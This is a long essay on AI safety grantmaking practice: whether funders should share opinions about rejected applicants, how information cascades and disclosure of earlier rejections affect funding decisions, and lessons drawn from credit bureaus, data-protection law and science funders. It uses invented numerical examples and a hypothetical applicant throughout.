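Moskovitz has since returned as a donor to Lightcone Commons, a platform that Lightcone runs, and Manifund reports a tentative plan to put about $5m into the platform's first round. That money is for the projects the platform funds, though Lightcone charges a 3% fee on top of most grants.

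### Apart Research, and the projects that closed

Apart Research runs weekend research competitions and then trains some of the people who do well in them. In June 2025, it appealed urgently for funding. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, it wanted $954,800, enough for about a year, with almost three-quarters for the pay of eight staff. Apart warned that it might have to shut down or shrink drastically. It also said it would scale its plans to whatever it raised, so half the money would last about six months.

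Apart Research was changing its leadership at the same time. It told donors that its chief executive, Esben Kran, had become chairman and would run it only until the board found a replacement, while also building a for-profit sister company called Seldon. Apart survived, and later in 2025 it described itself as "operating at capacity" and was asking for more money to take on more of its qualified applicants.

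These three cases make survival look easier than it is. All three organisations had supporters to appeal to, and their appeals are public. A group that closes has little reason to publish an account of its finances, and a solo researcher who loses a grant may just take another job.

The one reasonably clear closure is Lightspeed Grants, a Lightcone programme that Habryka hoped would attract major donors besides Tallinn. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, Habryka wrote that work on it stopped in large part because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. Habryka's impression was that Open Philanthropy thought the programme a waste of time and money and had never seriously considered the request. Moskovitz replied that it was regrettable if Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged attempts to bring in more donors. Lightspeed Grants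 had used the same system as SFF for combining evaluators' judgments, and in 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons with a redesigned version of that system.

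## What should funders tell each other about applicants?

When GTR opens Dorota's proposal, it could ask the Transformative AI Fund why it rejected her. The fund might answer that it ran out of money, or that one of her former colleagues had made an allegation against her. Funders could then pass the allegation to one another without Dorota ever hearing it.

### What application forms allow

The clearest rules are in Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*, a guide written before the funder became Coefficient Giving. By default, staff and a few outside advisers see each application, and applicants can mark anything they want only staff to read. In a small number of cases the team may want to share an application with another funder, but it does so only if the application form asked about this and the applicant agreed.

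In its AI governance call, Coefficient Giving asked applicants for the same permission, though they had to accept that outside advisers might read their work. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for people who want to found AI safety organisations offers to forward the best for-profit proposals to investors "with your consent." But in a 2026 call on global health and AI, Deena Mousa of Coefficient Giving reversed the default. If Coefficient likes a project but can't support it, it may send the application to other funders unless the applicant objects.

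Funding circles, groups of donors who review applications together, are just as divided. The Meta Charity Funding Circle asks applicants whether it may share their applications, while the Global Health Funding Circle shares them unless applicants tick a box to opt out.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allows itself to share more. It may show an application to other funders who might want to support the work, or to evaluate it afterwards when making other decisions. Any further sharing of the application or of SFF's evaluations needs permission.

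An older form, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, required applicants to let SFF pass the application to other funders. Applicants could decide separately whether reviewers could reveal that they had applied, how much they had asked for, their scores, and what reviewers had written about them. The form warned that some reviewers might look more favorably on applicants who allowed more.

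Apart from SFF's, these forms cover sharing the application but don't mention sharing the funder's opinion of it. They mostly help applicants whom a funder liked but couldn't afford to fund. Similarly, EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund will publish quarterly reports explaining some of its grants, but the plan doesn't mention explaining refusals. So funders mostly learn about refusals, and the reasons for them, informally.

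### Asking around

The fullest public discussion of this is in the comments on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), the list of anonymised LTFF refusals described earlier. Scott Alexander asked why funders didn't have a private chat channel to ask each other about particular applicants. Linch replied that something like this was in progress. It might connect the LTFF, its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure, Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff, Lightspeed Grants, Manifund and perhaps a few European groups, but it could not systematically include universities, governments or rich individuals.

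Caleb Parikh added that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been doing this "semi-systematically" for about a year. Data protection and the sensitivity of the information still made it hard for most applications.

Whole applications moved between the two funders as well. Open Philanthropy told applicants to one of its calls that it might, with their permission, refer them to the LTFF. In 2023 the LTFF was looking for a way to send Open Philanthropy applications for projects it liked but had no money to fund. The LTFF's chair worked at Open Philanthropy, but this helped less than one might expect, apparently because Open Philanthropy didn't want to commit to evaluating whatever the LTFF sent. The plan was to let Open Philanthropy look at some of these applications without obliging it to.

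Manifund's Austin Chen thought checks were too slow for small grants but worthwhile above about $50,000, so Dorota's $60,000 would only just qualify. A funder that works in rounds can ask colleagues for red flags on 40 names at once, but one that decides every day has to interrupt them for each applicant and wait for the slowest to answer. Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on two of its roughly 20 grants.

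It isn't clear whether funders ever used the channel Linch described. Two of the funders on the list, the LTFF and Lightspeed Grants, have since closed, and several of the funders Dorota can now apply to didn't make grants on this scale in 2023.

### Publish it, pass it on or drop it

Linch's case against publishing refusals rested on privacy, time, fairness to applicants and the danger that other funders would copy a verdict.

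A commenter called Yellow replied that the same reasons count against sharing refusals privately. Few facts are too private to publish but suitable to share among grantmakers. Private sharing may even make some of the dangers worse, because an applicant can't answer a criticism she never sees. Yellow concluded that most of what the funders wanted to share should either be made public or not be shared at all.

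I agree with most of Yellow's argument. A two-line private message takes much less time than a public statement and humiliates nobody. But the fear that others will copy a subjective verdict applies at least as strongly to a private message, because its readers are the people who decide on grants.

The two sides are closer on particular kinds of information than on the principle. A third participant, Tiresias, took a position between them.

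| What the funder knows | Linch's view | The commenters' views |
|---|---|---|
| It refused the project | Other funders often don't think to ask, and a standard question would help | Yellow: a donor who is relying on the LTFF's judgement should check |
| The proposal fell below its bar | Don't share | Yellow and Tiresias agree |
| An earlier grant produced little | Share if the results are private. If they are public, the next funder can usually judge them | Tiresias: share if you assessed the work yourself. Yellow: publish the failure of a large grant, and overlook a single failure on a small one |
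| An expert thinks poorly of the work | Share if the next funder doesn't know the field | Both: the next funder should make its own enquiries |
| There are concerns about conduct | Share the evidence if the source agrees, and otherwise only the conclusion | Tiresias: share if reasonably verified. Yellow: make plagiarism and faked data public, and be wary of passing on vaguer worries |
| The applicant or someone else told it something in confidence | Don't share | Neither discusses this separately |

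So nobody in the exchange thought funders should tell each other "we didn't find the proposal good enough." That is the reason for a large share of refusals, probably including Dorota's.

They disagreed most about sharing experts' opinions, such as that of the outside scientist who told Linch that an applicant's supposedly new research was routine. Yellow saw this as one person's judgement and thought other funders should reach their own. Linch saw it as a question of character, because the applicant had misled the fund, and doubted that other funders would have the time or skill to discover this themselves.

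A funder can avoid this dispute by passing on something the next funder can check. If the work is routine, there should be earlier papers that do the same thing. The titles of three of them would be more useful than a scientist's opinion, and nobody would have to decide whether the applicant had been dishonest or just hadn't read the papers.

The most doubtful item on Linch's list is sharing a conclusion about someone's conduct when the source won't let the evidence be shared too. Suppose a former colleague complains about Dorota to one funder, which tells two others that it has "concerns," and both reject her. When a fourth funder asks around, it hears from three worried funders, though there has been only one complaint and nobody has asked Dorota about it. Sometimes a funder can't reveal more, for example when a junior employee reports harassment and would be easy to identify. It can still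 say how many independent accounts it has, whether it checked them, and whether the applicant has had a chance to respond.

Another commenter, weeatquince, was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling each other anything that they weren't also willing to tell the applicant. A rule against this would only require funders to show an applicant what they had already written to another funder. They wouldn't have to write feedback for everyone they refuse, which they say they don't have time to do.

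Chen had a similar idea for a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read, and was happy to share 97% of Manifund's thoughts with everyone, including applicants. Linch thanked weeatquince for the comment but didn't adopt the rule. Time wasn't the only obstacle to giving feedback at the LTFF. Linch had once written fairly detailed feedback for an applicant but was talked out of sending it, and later thought that was probably right.

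The rule would silence some people with serious complaints who fear retaliation, so it needs an exception for them. It seems sound for everything else in the table. If a funder would be embarrassed to show Dorota its comments on her competence, it has a good reason to check them before sending them to GTR.

Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of AI Safety Impact Markets, wanted to go further and make comments public by default. Most people Drescher had talked to were eager for criticism they could use to improve their plans. People who know an applicant well could also correct false rumours. In Drescher's example, a long-term flatmate explains that a rumour that someone is a drug addict is wrong. But the public discussion may spread the rumour to many more people, and the correction reaches only those who read it. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes, more narrowly, that reviewers publish their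 opinions of projects and build a public track record.

### How two mistakes can decide for everyone

Linch worried that published refusals would cause information cascades, in which people copy earlier decisions and stop using their own evidence. This can happen even when funders are sensible. In the invented pool from before, 20% of projects are good, and each funder likes 50% of good projects and 5% of weak ones. Suppose ten funders decide one after another, knowing every earlier decision, and each funds a project if it thinks the project is more likely to be good than weak. Suppose also that Dorota's project is good.

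1. The first funder misjudges it and refuses.
2. The second funder reads it, makes the same mistake and refuses. There is a 25% chance of both mistakes happening.
3. The third funder likes it. With no other information, it would put the chance that the project is good at 71%. After two refusals it puts the chance at only 41%, so it refuses.
4. The fourth funder likes it too. It can't tell what the third thought, because the third would have refused either way. So it is in the same position as the third, and refuses.

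The remaining six funders face the same choice as the fourth, so Dorota could get nothing even if all eight later funders like the project.

The problem gets worse if funders treat every refusal as a separate judgement. Suppose a tenth funder sees nine refusals. Only the first two contain any information, so before reading the proposal, the funder should put the chance that the project is good at 6.5%. A funder who counts all nine might put it below one in a thousand.

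The table shows what happens to all 1,000 projects.

| What ten funders share | Good projects funded (of 200) | Weak projects funded (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and any one of them can pay | 200 | 321 |
| Verdicts, before the next funder decides | 150 | 78 |
| Scores, after all ten have judged alone | 189 | 9 |

Sharing verdicts prevents most of the mistaken grants, and it is better than sharing nothing if a weak project wastes as much as a good one gains. But the ten funders get exactly the results that two would have got, so the other eight funders' judgement goes unused. In the last row, the same ten funders use everything they know. They fund a project that three of them like, which has a 74% chance of being good, but not one that only two like, which has a 13% chance.

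The last row also takes a lot of work, because all ten funders have to read all 1,000 proposals, which makes 10,000 readings. Copying verdicts takes about 1,860, since nobody after the second funder has to read anything. If three funders scored every proposal separately and then backed those that at least two of them liked, they would need 3,000 readings and would fund 100 good projects and 6 weak ones.

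Cascades are less of a danger to funders who care mainly about rare successes. If a good project is worth ten times what a weak one wastes, a funder should support a project even when its chance of success is about 10%. It then takes six refusals to start a cascade, and a good project has only a 1.6% chance of getting six in a row.

Approvals can start cascades too, which matters for organisations that need several funders. If the first funder says yes, the second will agree even if it dislikes the project, because the first one's approval outweighs its own doubts. In the earlier example, an organisation needs approval from four of ten funders. If each funder sees the earlier verdicts instead of deciding independently, and the stakes are equal, a good organisation's chance of getting four approvals falls from 83% to 74%, while a weak one's rises from 0.1% to about 6%. The donors who told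 an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they expected the LTFF to do so risked this kind of mistake, and in some cases the approvals they were copying didn't exist.

How much a funder should defer to others therefore depends on how much the others defer. Michael Dickens suggested in the same comment thread that people should rely on other evaluators more in fields where most evaluators do their own research, and less in fields where most copy each other. Dickens thought effective altruist grantmaking might be the first kind of field and venture capital the second. AI safety seems to have both kinds of donor, and a list of refusals doesn't show which donors did their own research and which copied others.

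A funder can protect itself with little effort by reading the proposal and writing down a score first, then asking the other funders only if it wants to fund the project. In the earlier example, where ten funders read about 6,800 proposals and approved 521, they would make 521 enquiries. The funder should then ask why the others refused and whether they already knew of another refusal when they decided. If GTR learns that one funder ran out of money and another was following the first, it can ignore both refusals. If it learns that someone has already run Dorota's main experiment, it can look up the result. If GTR knew only that two funders had refused her, it would count that against her equally in both cases.

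### What lenders put on record

Lenders have long shared information about borrowers through credit registers and private credit bureaus. These mainly record what borrowers did, such as whether they paid on time. American credit reports, for example, don't show when a lender has turned someone down. A lender can therefore learn that an applicant defaulted without copying another lender's opinion.

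Shared records of defaults help lenders avoid bad borrowers and give borrowers a reason to repay. The same could be true of grants. Suppose a researcher spends a $60,000 grant and never reports back, and the other nine funders don't know. If each has a 50% chance of liking the next proposal, the researcher is almost certain to get another grant. If a shared record cut each funder's chance of saying yes to 5%, the overall chance would drop to 37%. A researcher who knew this in advance would be more likely to report back.

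Honest borrowers also gain, since a good record helps them with a bank they have never used. If Dorota had finished a small project on time for one funder, a record of that would similarly help her with GTR.

Some economists who study credit also argue for sharing defaults and little else. If lenders shared their full opinions of every borrower, one missed payment would hardly change the reputation of someone they all admired, so that borrower would have less to fear from missing it. Similarly, if AI safety funders shared their full opinions of applicants, a well-connected researcher might get away with an unfinished project that would ruin a newcomer's chances of funding.

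The evidence from banking is encouraging but indirect. Shaffer found higher losses in crowded markets on commercial loans but not on consumer loans, and shared credit bureaus may explain the difference.

Loan repayment is much easier to record than the success of research, though, because a careful experiment can find nothing and still be worth the money. A register that counted negative results as failures would push researchers towards projects with predictable results, or towards exaggerating their findings. A better register would record only whether the grantee delivered the promised report, and link to it so that the next funder could judge its quality.

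Credit reporting also has rules for correcting errors and removing old information. In the United States, credit bureaus have to take most late payments and defaults off a consumer's report after seven years. Consumers can see their reports and dispute mistakes, which the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. A lender that refuses someone because of a report has to tell them which bureau it came from. Funders who talk in a private channel have no such rules unless they create them.

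Grantees have less incentive to deliver if they know that the record of a failure will eventually be erased. But many AI safety applicants are at the start of their careers, and a project that someone abandoned at 22 is poor evidence about them at 29. For small grants, keeping records for two or three years would probably be enough.

### What the law allows

Data-protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom covers opinions about an identifiable person as well as facts. A funder needs a legal basis for sharing either, such as the applicant's consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests and rights don't outweigh. The foundation behind GTR is in Berlin, so EU rules probably apply to what it says about Dorota. Health information has stronger protection, and Linch's example of something to keep back, that a grantee didn't complete a project because of a family tragedy,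 could easily include health information.

Coefficient Giving's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says Coefficient may occasionally share personal information with funding partners. This is broader than the permission questions on its forms, and an applicant who ticked "no" would reasonably expect Coefficient to follow that answer. Depending on where they live, applicants may have the right to see, correct or delete the information Coefficient holds about them, or to object to how Coefficient uses it. Residents of Minnesota and Oregon can also ask for a list of the organisations that have received their information. The policy sets no fixed date for erasing old applications. Coefficient keeps information for as long as it decides it needs it or the law requires it.

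Under EU and UK law, people can usually get a copy of the information an organisation holds about them, with some exceptions, for example to protect other people. So applicants may be able to read what funders wrote about them in a private channel. This gives funders a practical reason to follow weeatquince's rule even if they don't accept it in principle.

Defamation is the other main risk. In many countries, a false factual claim that damages someone's reputation can be defamatory even if only one other person hears it. Truth is normally a defence, and honest opinions usually have some protection. English and American courts also give some protection to good-faith statements between people with a proper shared interest in the subject, as with job references. A funder can lose that protection by acting out of malice or telling people who have no need to know.

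The details vary by country, but saying "we never received the final report" is much safer than saying "she's dishonest". It is also more useful to the next funder, who can ask Dorota for the report. Replying to one funder that asked is safer than messaging 50 that didn't ask.

### A list that funders can query

The 2023 argument between Zabel and Woods about harmful projects led to a proposal to limit how many people hear about a refusal. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, someone replying to Woods's plan for discussion channels pointed out that negative feedback is often personal. The idea may be good, but the applicant may be untrustworthy or likely to carry it out so badly that nobody else can try again. The risk that the applicant hears about such a comment grows with the number of funders who can read it.

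The commenter who proposed the alternative wanted a trusted third party to keep a list of every proposal that any participating funder had refused. A funder considering a project would ask whether it was on the list. If it was, the third party would put the two funders in touch so they could talk privately.

The list wouldn't need to contain opinions. Cautious funders would find out whom to ask, and the proposals wouldn't automatically go to dozens of donors willing to take risks. The commenter admitted the scheme was complicated.

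A match would still reveal that another funder had rejected the project, so funders would need to record their own scores before sending a query. The third party would need applicants' permission to hold their names, and a rule for deleting old entries. It would also have to recognise a project even if the applicant had changed its title or description.

Another proposal in the same discussion was that funders rate each application anonymously as probably beneficial, probably harmful or no opinion. The running total would appear beside the application, and the platform would remove the project once a majority of all funders seemed likely to consider it harmful. This would take less time than writing comments. But showing the total to funders who haven't yet rated the application is likely to start a cascade, so the platform should hide it from each funder until they have.

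The weakness of the query list is that it helps only funders who choose to use it. A donor who is sure that a project is wonderful may not ask, and this is the donor most likely to fund a harmful project that everyone else has refused. People who fund regrantors could partly fix this by requiring them to query the list before making any grant above, say, Chen's $50,000. They could still let regrantors make the grant whatever the answer.

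## Should applicants disclose earlier rejections?

Funders wouldn't need a query list if applicants told each funder who had already refused them. Dorota knows her own history better than any third party, and it would take her five minutes to write down. But the Transformative AI Fund gave her no reason, so she could tell GTR only that another funder had looked at her proposal and rejected it.

### What application forms ask

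A question about other funding can cover money the applicant already has, pending applications, and refusals. Funders ask about the first two mainly to avoid paying twice for the same work. If BlueDot and GTR each gave Dorota $60,000 for the same six months, one of the grants would be wasted. Only a refusal is a reason to doubt the project itself.

On an application form it has since replaced, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked charities what money they had, where else they were applying and how likely those applications were to succeed. It also included a required question about funders who had "declined your request" for the same or similar work, and asked applicants to guess why.

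An optional question covered "conspicuously absent funding sources", meaning earlier supporters who were not backing the new plans. The answer could reveal more than a list of refusals, because an earlier supporter has seen the applicant's work, while a funder who has never met the applicant may have spent ten minutes on the proposal. If the hypothetical team with six years of disappointing results had answered the question, it would have had to explain why its first funder had left.

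Most of the other forms ask for less. Open Philanthropy's *University Group Funding* form, which predates the funder's change of name, asks student groups about grants from the past two years and whether they have "recently applied or are planning to apply for other funding sources". The only rejection it asks about is one from Open Philanthropy itself, because applicants must give the outcome of their last application there. The Meta Charity Funding Circle asks about past or planned funding from EA Funds or Open Philanthropy, and whether the applicant has already spoken to any of the circle's members.

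The British research agency ARIA pays the full cost of projects in its Safeguarded AI programme, but some applicants offer to add money. In its *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 Proposal Guidelines*, ARIA asks them who is contributing it and whether it is "already secured". The short enquiry form for *Secure AI Grants*, now closed, has no question about other funding. The main form that the Foresight Institute used for its AI safety grants in late 2024 had none either, though applicants also had to fill in a separate proposal document.

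Informal advice follows the same pattern. In *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, a guest manager of the LTFF's sister fund recommends applying to several funders and telling each about the others, but the advice doesn't cover telling one funder about another's rejection. At least one applicant who applied this way won approval from both that fund and Open Philanthropy, for different amounts, and the two funders then worked out who would pay for what.

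An earlier rejection can sometimes help an applicant. Coefficient Giving's AI governance call, for example, welcomed small projects that other funders had rejected, so someone in Dorota's position would have had good reason to mention one.

### Why tell, and why not

GTR is thinking of spending $60,000 and would probably like to know that a more experienced team decided against the same project. Dorota shouldn't lie if GTR asks, but it is harder to see why she has a duty to bring up the rejection if it doesn't. Job applicants don't normally list the employers who turned them down, and employers don't feel deceived.

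Disclosure would also reduce the work of checking. In the earlier example, ten funders with the ordinary bar approve a total of 521 projects. Asking the other nine funders about each project would take about 4,700 enquiries. If applicants named the funders who had refused them, about 1,500 would be enough, one for each earlier refusal.

An applicant can also add context that a funder would leave out. The commenter weeatquince, who objected to grantmakers sharing things they wouldn't tell applicants, answered funders' questions about earlier applications by repeating the feedback and saying which parts seemed right and which didn't. A new funder can learn a lot from such an answer about how the applicant handles criticism. But most rejected applicants have no feedback to repeat.

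The main argument against disclosure is that funders can give an earlier rejection too much weight. Kat Woods, whose programme showed each application to about 50 funders, pointed out that good scientists, authors and company founders expect many rejections before someone says yes, while people in effective altruism often give up after one. When funders often make mistakes, a good project needs persistence, and a funder that holds every rejection against an applicant punishes that persistence.

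Newcomers may have the most to lose from disclosing rejections. One supporter of Woods's programme had heard that every funder asks new ventures why some other funder isn't already backing them. People who know the big funders personally can answer that, but those who don't may never get started because each funder is waiting for another to go first. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a small project's pilot happens.

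When PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, was raising money online, a reader publicly asked what SFF and other funders had said about it, as far as it could share. The reader was worried about adverse selection, but also that a whole community could miss good opportunities by relying too much on a few grantmakers.

Another reader suggested that the lack of support might have little to do with quality, because several major funders had invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. A third reader replied that Tallinn leaves SFF's decisions to other people for this reason, though those people might still favour the industry more than they realise.

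PauseAI US answered that it had passed SFF's first stage, was waiting for feedback and would share what it could. An organisation that is now rejected in SFF's main round would have no feedback to share, since SFF gives it only to applicants it recommends for funding.

The exchange also shows how hard it is to interpret an unexplained refusal. Depending on their sympathies, readers can blame a conflict of interest or assume the work is poor. Asking applicants to guess the reason, as SFF did, won't settle it, because few will write that the funder probably thought they weren't very good.

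### An experiment with rejected papers

Computer science conferences have the same problem on a much larger scale, since authors often send a rejected paper straight to the next conference. Some conferences have asked authors to disclose earlier rejections. In 2019 EMNLP, a language-processing conference, let authors choose whether to answer and showed the answers only to senior organisers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, required authors to declare what they had changed since a rejection, and IJCAI, a general AI conference, required them to put the full earlier reviews in front of the paper.

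Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested how knowing about an earlier rejection affects reviewers. They recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, who thought they were only trying out as reviewers for ICML, a big machine-learning conference. Each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers that matched their interests. A random half saw a line in a small checklist on the first page stating that NeurIPS, another big machine-learning conference, had rejected the paper the year before. The other half saw the same papers without that line.

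Across the 133 usable reviews, reviewers who knew about the supposed rejection scored papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They marked papers down most for quality, by 0.46 points out of five, and somewhat less for clarity and significance. The drop for originality was smaller and could have been due to chance. Reviewers who knew about the supposed rejection were no less confident in their scores than the others.

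A difference of 0.78 can matter a lot near a cutoff. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. With three reviewers, a one-point change from one reviewer makes that difference. But better papers tend to get better scores, so the comparison overstates the effect of a random extra point.

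The participants were novices, and experienced grantmakers might react differently. They also wanted to impress the people recruiting them, which may have made them reluctant to praise something that NeurIPS had turned down. And they knew only that it had been rejected, not what the earlier reviewers had said or what the authors had changed, which is the information that would help most.

The experiment doesn't show whether the lower scores were less accurate, because nobody knows how good the 19 papers were. A careful reviewer should lower their estimate a little after hearing that another reviewer rejected the work, by an amount that depends on who that reviewer was.

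When two reviewers scored the same paper and only one knew about its earlier rejection, that reviewer gave the higher score 42% of the time, counting ties as half. If scores follow a bell curve, this is a penalty of about 0.29 standard deviations. In the invented pool of projects, a careful funder would take off about 0.39 standard deviations after a refusal from an ordinary funder, which approves half of the good projects. It would take off only 0.13 if the earlier funder turned away 80% of good projects, and 0.03 if it turned away 95%. A fixed penalty of 0.29 would therefore be a bit too lenient in the first case and about ten times too harsh in the last. Recent open rounds, which refuse about 94% of all applicants, are probably closer to the last case.

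The table shows what happens if ten funders with the ordinary bar all learn about earlier refusals, and applicants try one funder after another.

| How funders treat disclosed refusals | Good projects funded (of 200) | Weak projects funded (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore them | 200 | 321 |
| They take off 0.29 once, however many there are | 199 | 205 |
| They take off 0.29 for each refusal | 174 | 78 |

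A single small deduction works surprisingly well. It prevents more than a third of the mistaken grants and loses about one good project, because a good project has nine more funders to try and its chance at each is only slightly lower. With only three funders, the deduction works less well, stopping 34 weak projects but losing about a dozen good ones.

Deducting again for every refusal stops three-quarters of the mistaken grants, but 26 good projects go unfunded. If a good project gains ten times what a weak one wastes, the single deduction is the best of the three policies, and deducting for every refusal is slightly worse than ignoring refusals. These results also assume that everyone tells the truth and keeps applying. If people with good projects hear that refusals count against them and stop applying after the second one, disclosure could easily do more harm than good.

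### Scoring first

Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that organisers could hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed their own opinion. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, partly did this in 2017. It brought in reviews from some earlier conferences and let senior organisers see them only after the first round of reviewing.

This doesn't remove the influence of other people's opinions. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which medical school faculty scored real grant applications and then saw random scores that were presented as coming from other reviewers. 47% of the faculty changed their own scores, and all but one of those moved towards the random ones. Some may have wanted to help the panel agree, since real money depended on the result. But a funder that keeps the original score can at least see how far an evaluator moved after learning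 about a refusal, and ask why.

### Can disclosure stay voluntary?

If a funder makes the question optional to avoid the argument, it may not stay optional in practice. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why in 1981. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can either prove it or say nothing. Buyers assume the worst of sellers who say nothing.

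Suppose a funder receives applications from four groups of equal size, which ordinary funders have rejected zero, one, two and three times. Based on the earlier table, their projects have a 20%, 12%, 6.5% and 3.5% chance of being good, respectively. Suppose also that applicants can stay silent about earlier rejections but can't lie about them.

1. At first nobody mentions refusals, so the funder gives every project the average chance, about 10%.
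2. Applicants with one refusal or none are better than average, so they say how many they have had.
3. The funder works out that everyone still silent has had two or three refusals, and lowers its estimate for them to 5%. Applicants with two refusals now do better by admitting it.
4. Only applicants with three refusals are left, and their silence gives them away.

No funder has made disclosure compulsory, but applicants gain nothing by keeping quiet about earlier rejections. Economists call this unravelling. The optional sharing permissions on SFF's old form could have started the same process if some reviewers rewarded applicants who granted them.

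The argument assumes that applicants can't lie, which is a bad assumption for refusals. Dorota can prove that the Transformative AI Fund refused her by forwarding its email, but she can't prove that no other funder did. An applicant with three refusals can therefore claim to have none, or admit only to the most respectable one.

Suppose 100 applicants have had no refusals and 100 have had one, and half of those with a refusal hide it. The funder hears "none" from 150 people, whose projects have on average a 17% chance of being good. The 50 who disclose their refusal are given a 12% chance. The applicants who lied are therefore rated above those who told the truth, and only the applicants with no refusals are rated lower than they should be.

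Checking would help, but it has to be fairly thorough. With the penalty from the experiment, admitting a refusal cuts a good project's chance with the next funder from 50% to 39%. If the only punishment for lying is losing this grant, hiding the refusal improves the applicant's odds unless the funder catches at least 23% of such lies. For a weak project, the chance drops from 5% to 2.7%, and the threshold is about 47%. A funder that catches a third of the lies would therefore deter applicants with good projects from lying, but not those with weak ones. Both thresholds would be lower if a reputation for dishonesty followed the applicant to other funders.

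A funder can't check much about an applicant's earlier rejections without her permission, since other funders may refuse even to confirm that she applied. The funder could ask for this permission on the application form, alongside the list of rejections. It could then confirm the rejections she reported, but it would find any she left out only by asking funders she hadn't named.

Applicants may also have innocent reasons for not mentioning a rejection. In its 2026 call for people to found AI safety organisations, Coefficient Giving warned that it did not expect to answer every submission, and it planned to automatically filter out any that its systems judged to be AI-generated. An applicant who never heard back might reasonably not think of that as a rejection, and might not know why it happened. When a funder can't tell whether an applicant has anything to disclose, it can't safely assume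 that the applicant is hiding something.

The experience of ICFP, a functional programming conference, fits this better than it fits the simple theory. ICFP let authors upload their earlier reviews, but according to Stelmakh and colleagues, none did, and the conference dropped the option in 2020. If unravelling had worked, authors with fairly kind reviews would have uploaded them to stand out from those with harsh ones. But reviewers couldn't tell which papers had been rejected before, so authors lost nothing by staying silent.

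Journal editors favor disclosure more than authors do. In a survey of general medical journals that Stelmakh and colleagues cite, 45% of the editors who replied wanted authors to say whether another journal had rejected the paper, and 24% were against it. Many also worried that earlier reviews would bias the next reviewer.

### How science funders treat repeat applicants

Large science funders have strict rules about reapplying, but these rules mostly cover people who reapply to the same funder. That funder has its own records, so it doesn't have to rely on applicants' honesty.

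The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks researchers who resubmit a rejected application to begin with a one-page reply to the earlier reviewers. The new reviewers can see the earlier criticism and judge whether the applicant has dealt with it. Until 2009 a researcher could resubmit twice. NIH then cut this to once, and anyone rejected again had to propose something substantially different.

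NIH relaxed its limit on resubmissions in 2014. A researcher can now submit the same idea again as a new application, which must not mention the earlier reviews. Applicants can choose between showing how they responded to criticism and having the idea reviewed afresh. NIH reported that successful applicants got funding sooner under the strict limit. This would have happened even if reviewers were no better at choosing projects, because the limit removed the slowest way to win a grant.

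The European Research Council makes applicants with low scores wait before reapplying. Under its rules in the early 2020s, a lead researcher whose proposal got a C, the lowest grade at the first stage, usually had to skip the next two yearly calls. A B at that stage meant skipping one. Researchers who reached the second stage and narrowly lost could apply again the next year. This is much better than treating all rejections alike, because it delays the weakest proposals without delaying near misses.

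Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council counts each applicant's failures. Under a policy it introduced in 2009, it limited some researchers to one application in the next 12 months. The limit applied if, within two years, they had at least three proposals rejected either before the panel stage or after ranking in the bottom half at a panel, and had also won less than a quarter of their bids. Success rates rose afterwards, but this is weak evidence that the council funded better research, because fewer applications for the same money raise the success rate anyway, and the council had also stopped accepting most uninvited resubmissions.

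This policy would work very badly if AI safety funders copied it without changing the numbers. At an acceptance rate of 6%, about 83% of people who applied three times would have no successes, and most of them would fail the success-rate test through no particular fault of their own. SFF has a much milder limit of one application per yearly round for most applicants, which at least keeps its evaluators from reading the same project twice in the same round.

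Some science funders ask applicants about money from elsewhere. The US National Science Foundation, for example, has researchers list their current and pending support to check whether two grants would pay for the same work or whether someone has promised more hours than they have. The list doesn't include applications that other funders have rejected. Most of the AI safety forms also ask about current and pending support but not about rejections.

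### What Dorota could write

AI safety funders who want to know about earlier rejections should ask every applicant directly. If the question is optional, careful and honest people will answer it and others won't. The funder should explain how it will use the answers and show them to evaluators only after a first score. It should also limit the question to the past year or two and to substantially the same project. Without those limits, an applicant may have to decide whether a rejected summer project from 2022 counts.

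Applicants should also be able to report more than a yes or no. For example, 58 people in the grantmaking.ai round won a reviewer's endorsement but no grant, and they would be unwise to leave out the endorsement and write only "refused". Applicants should also promise to report the results of any pending applications. Otherwise, they could avoid disclosing any refusals by applying to every funder on the same day.

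For an applicant, the most useful thing to add is what has changed. It gives the next funder something to check in the proposal itself, whatever the last funder thought. Suppose Dorota has found out since November that another group had already run her main experiment, and has redesigned hers. Her statement to GTR might read:

> I have no other funding for this project. I applied to BlueDot on 24 November 2026 for $60,000 to cover the same six months, and I'm waiting for a decision. I'll tell you when I hear, and I won't accept two grants for the same work. The Transformative AI Fund refused an earlier version on 4 November 2026. It gave no reason, and I don't want to guess at one. Since then I've found a published paper that covers my original main experiment, so I've dropped that experiment. I now plan to test whether the paper's result holds when a model has been trained to hide its deception.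 The new design is on page 2, with a link to the paper. The budget is the same. You're welcome to ask either funder about my application.

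## How do shared application platforms change reapplying?

Dorota wrote her note to GTR for a single funder. If she posts the same proposal on a shared platform, dozens of funders can read it, and she may never learn which of them decided against it. Trying again takes her almost no effort. Whether that mainly helps good projects or weak ones depends on the platform's rules, especially who can see whose opinions and how many people have to agree.

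### Fifty donors and one form

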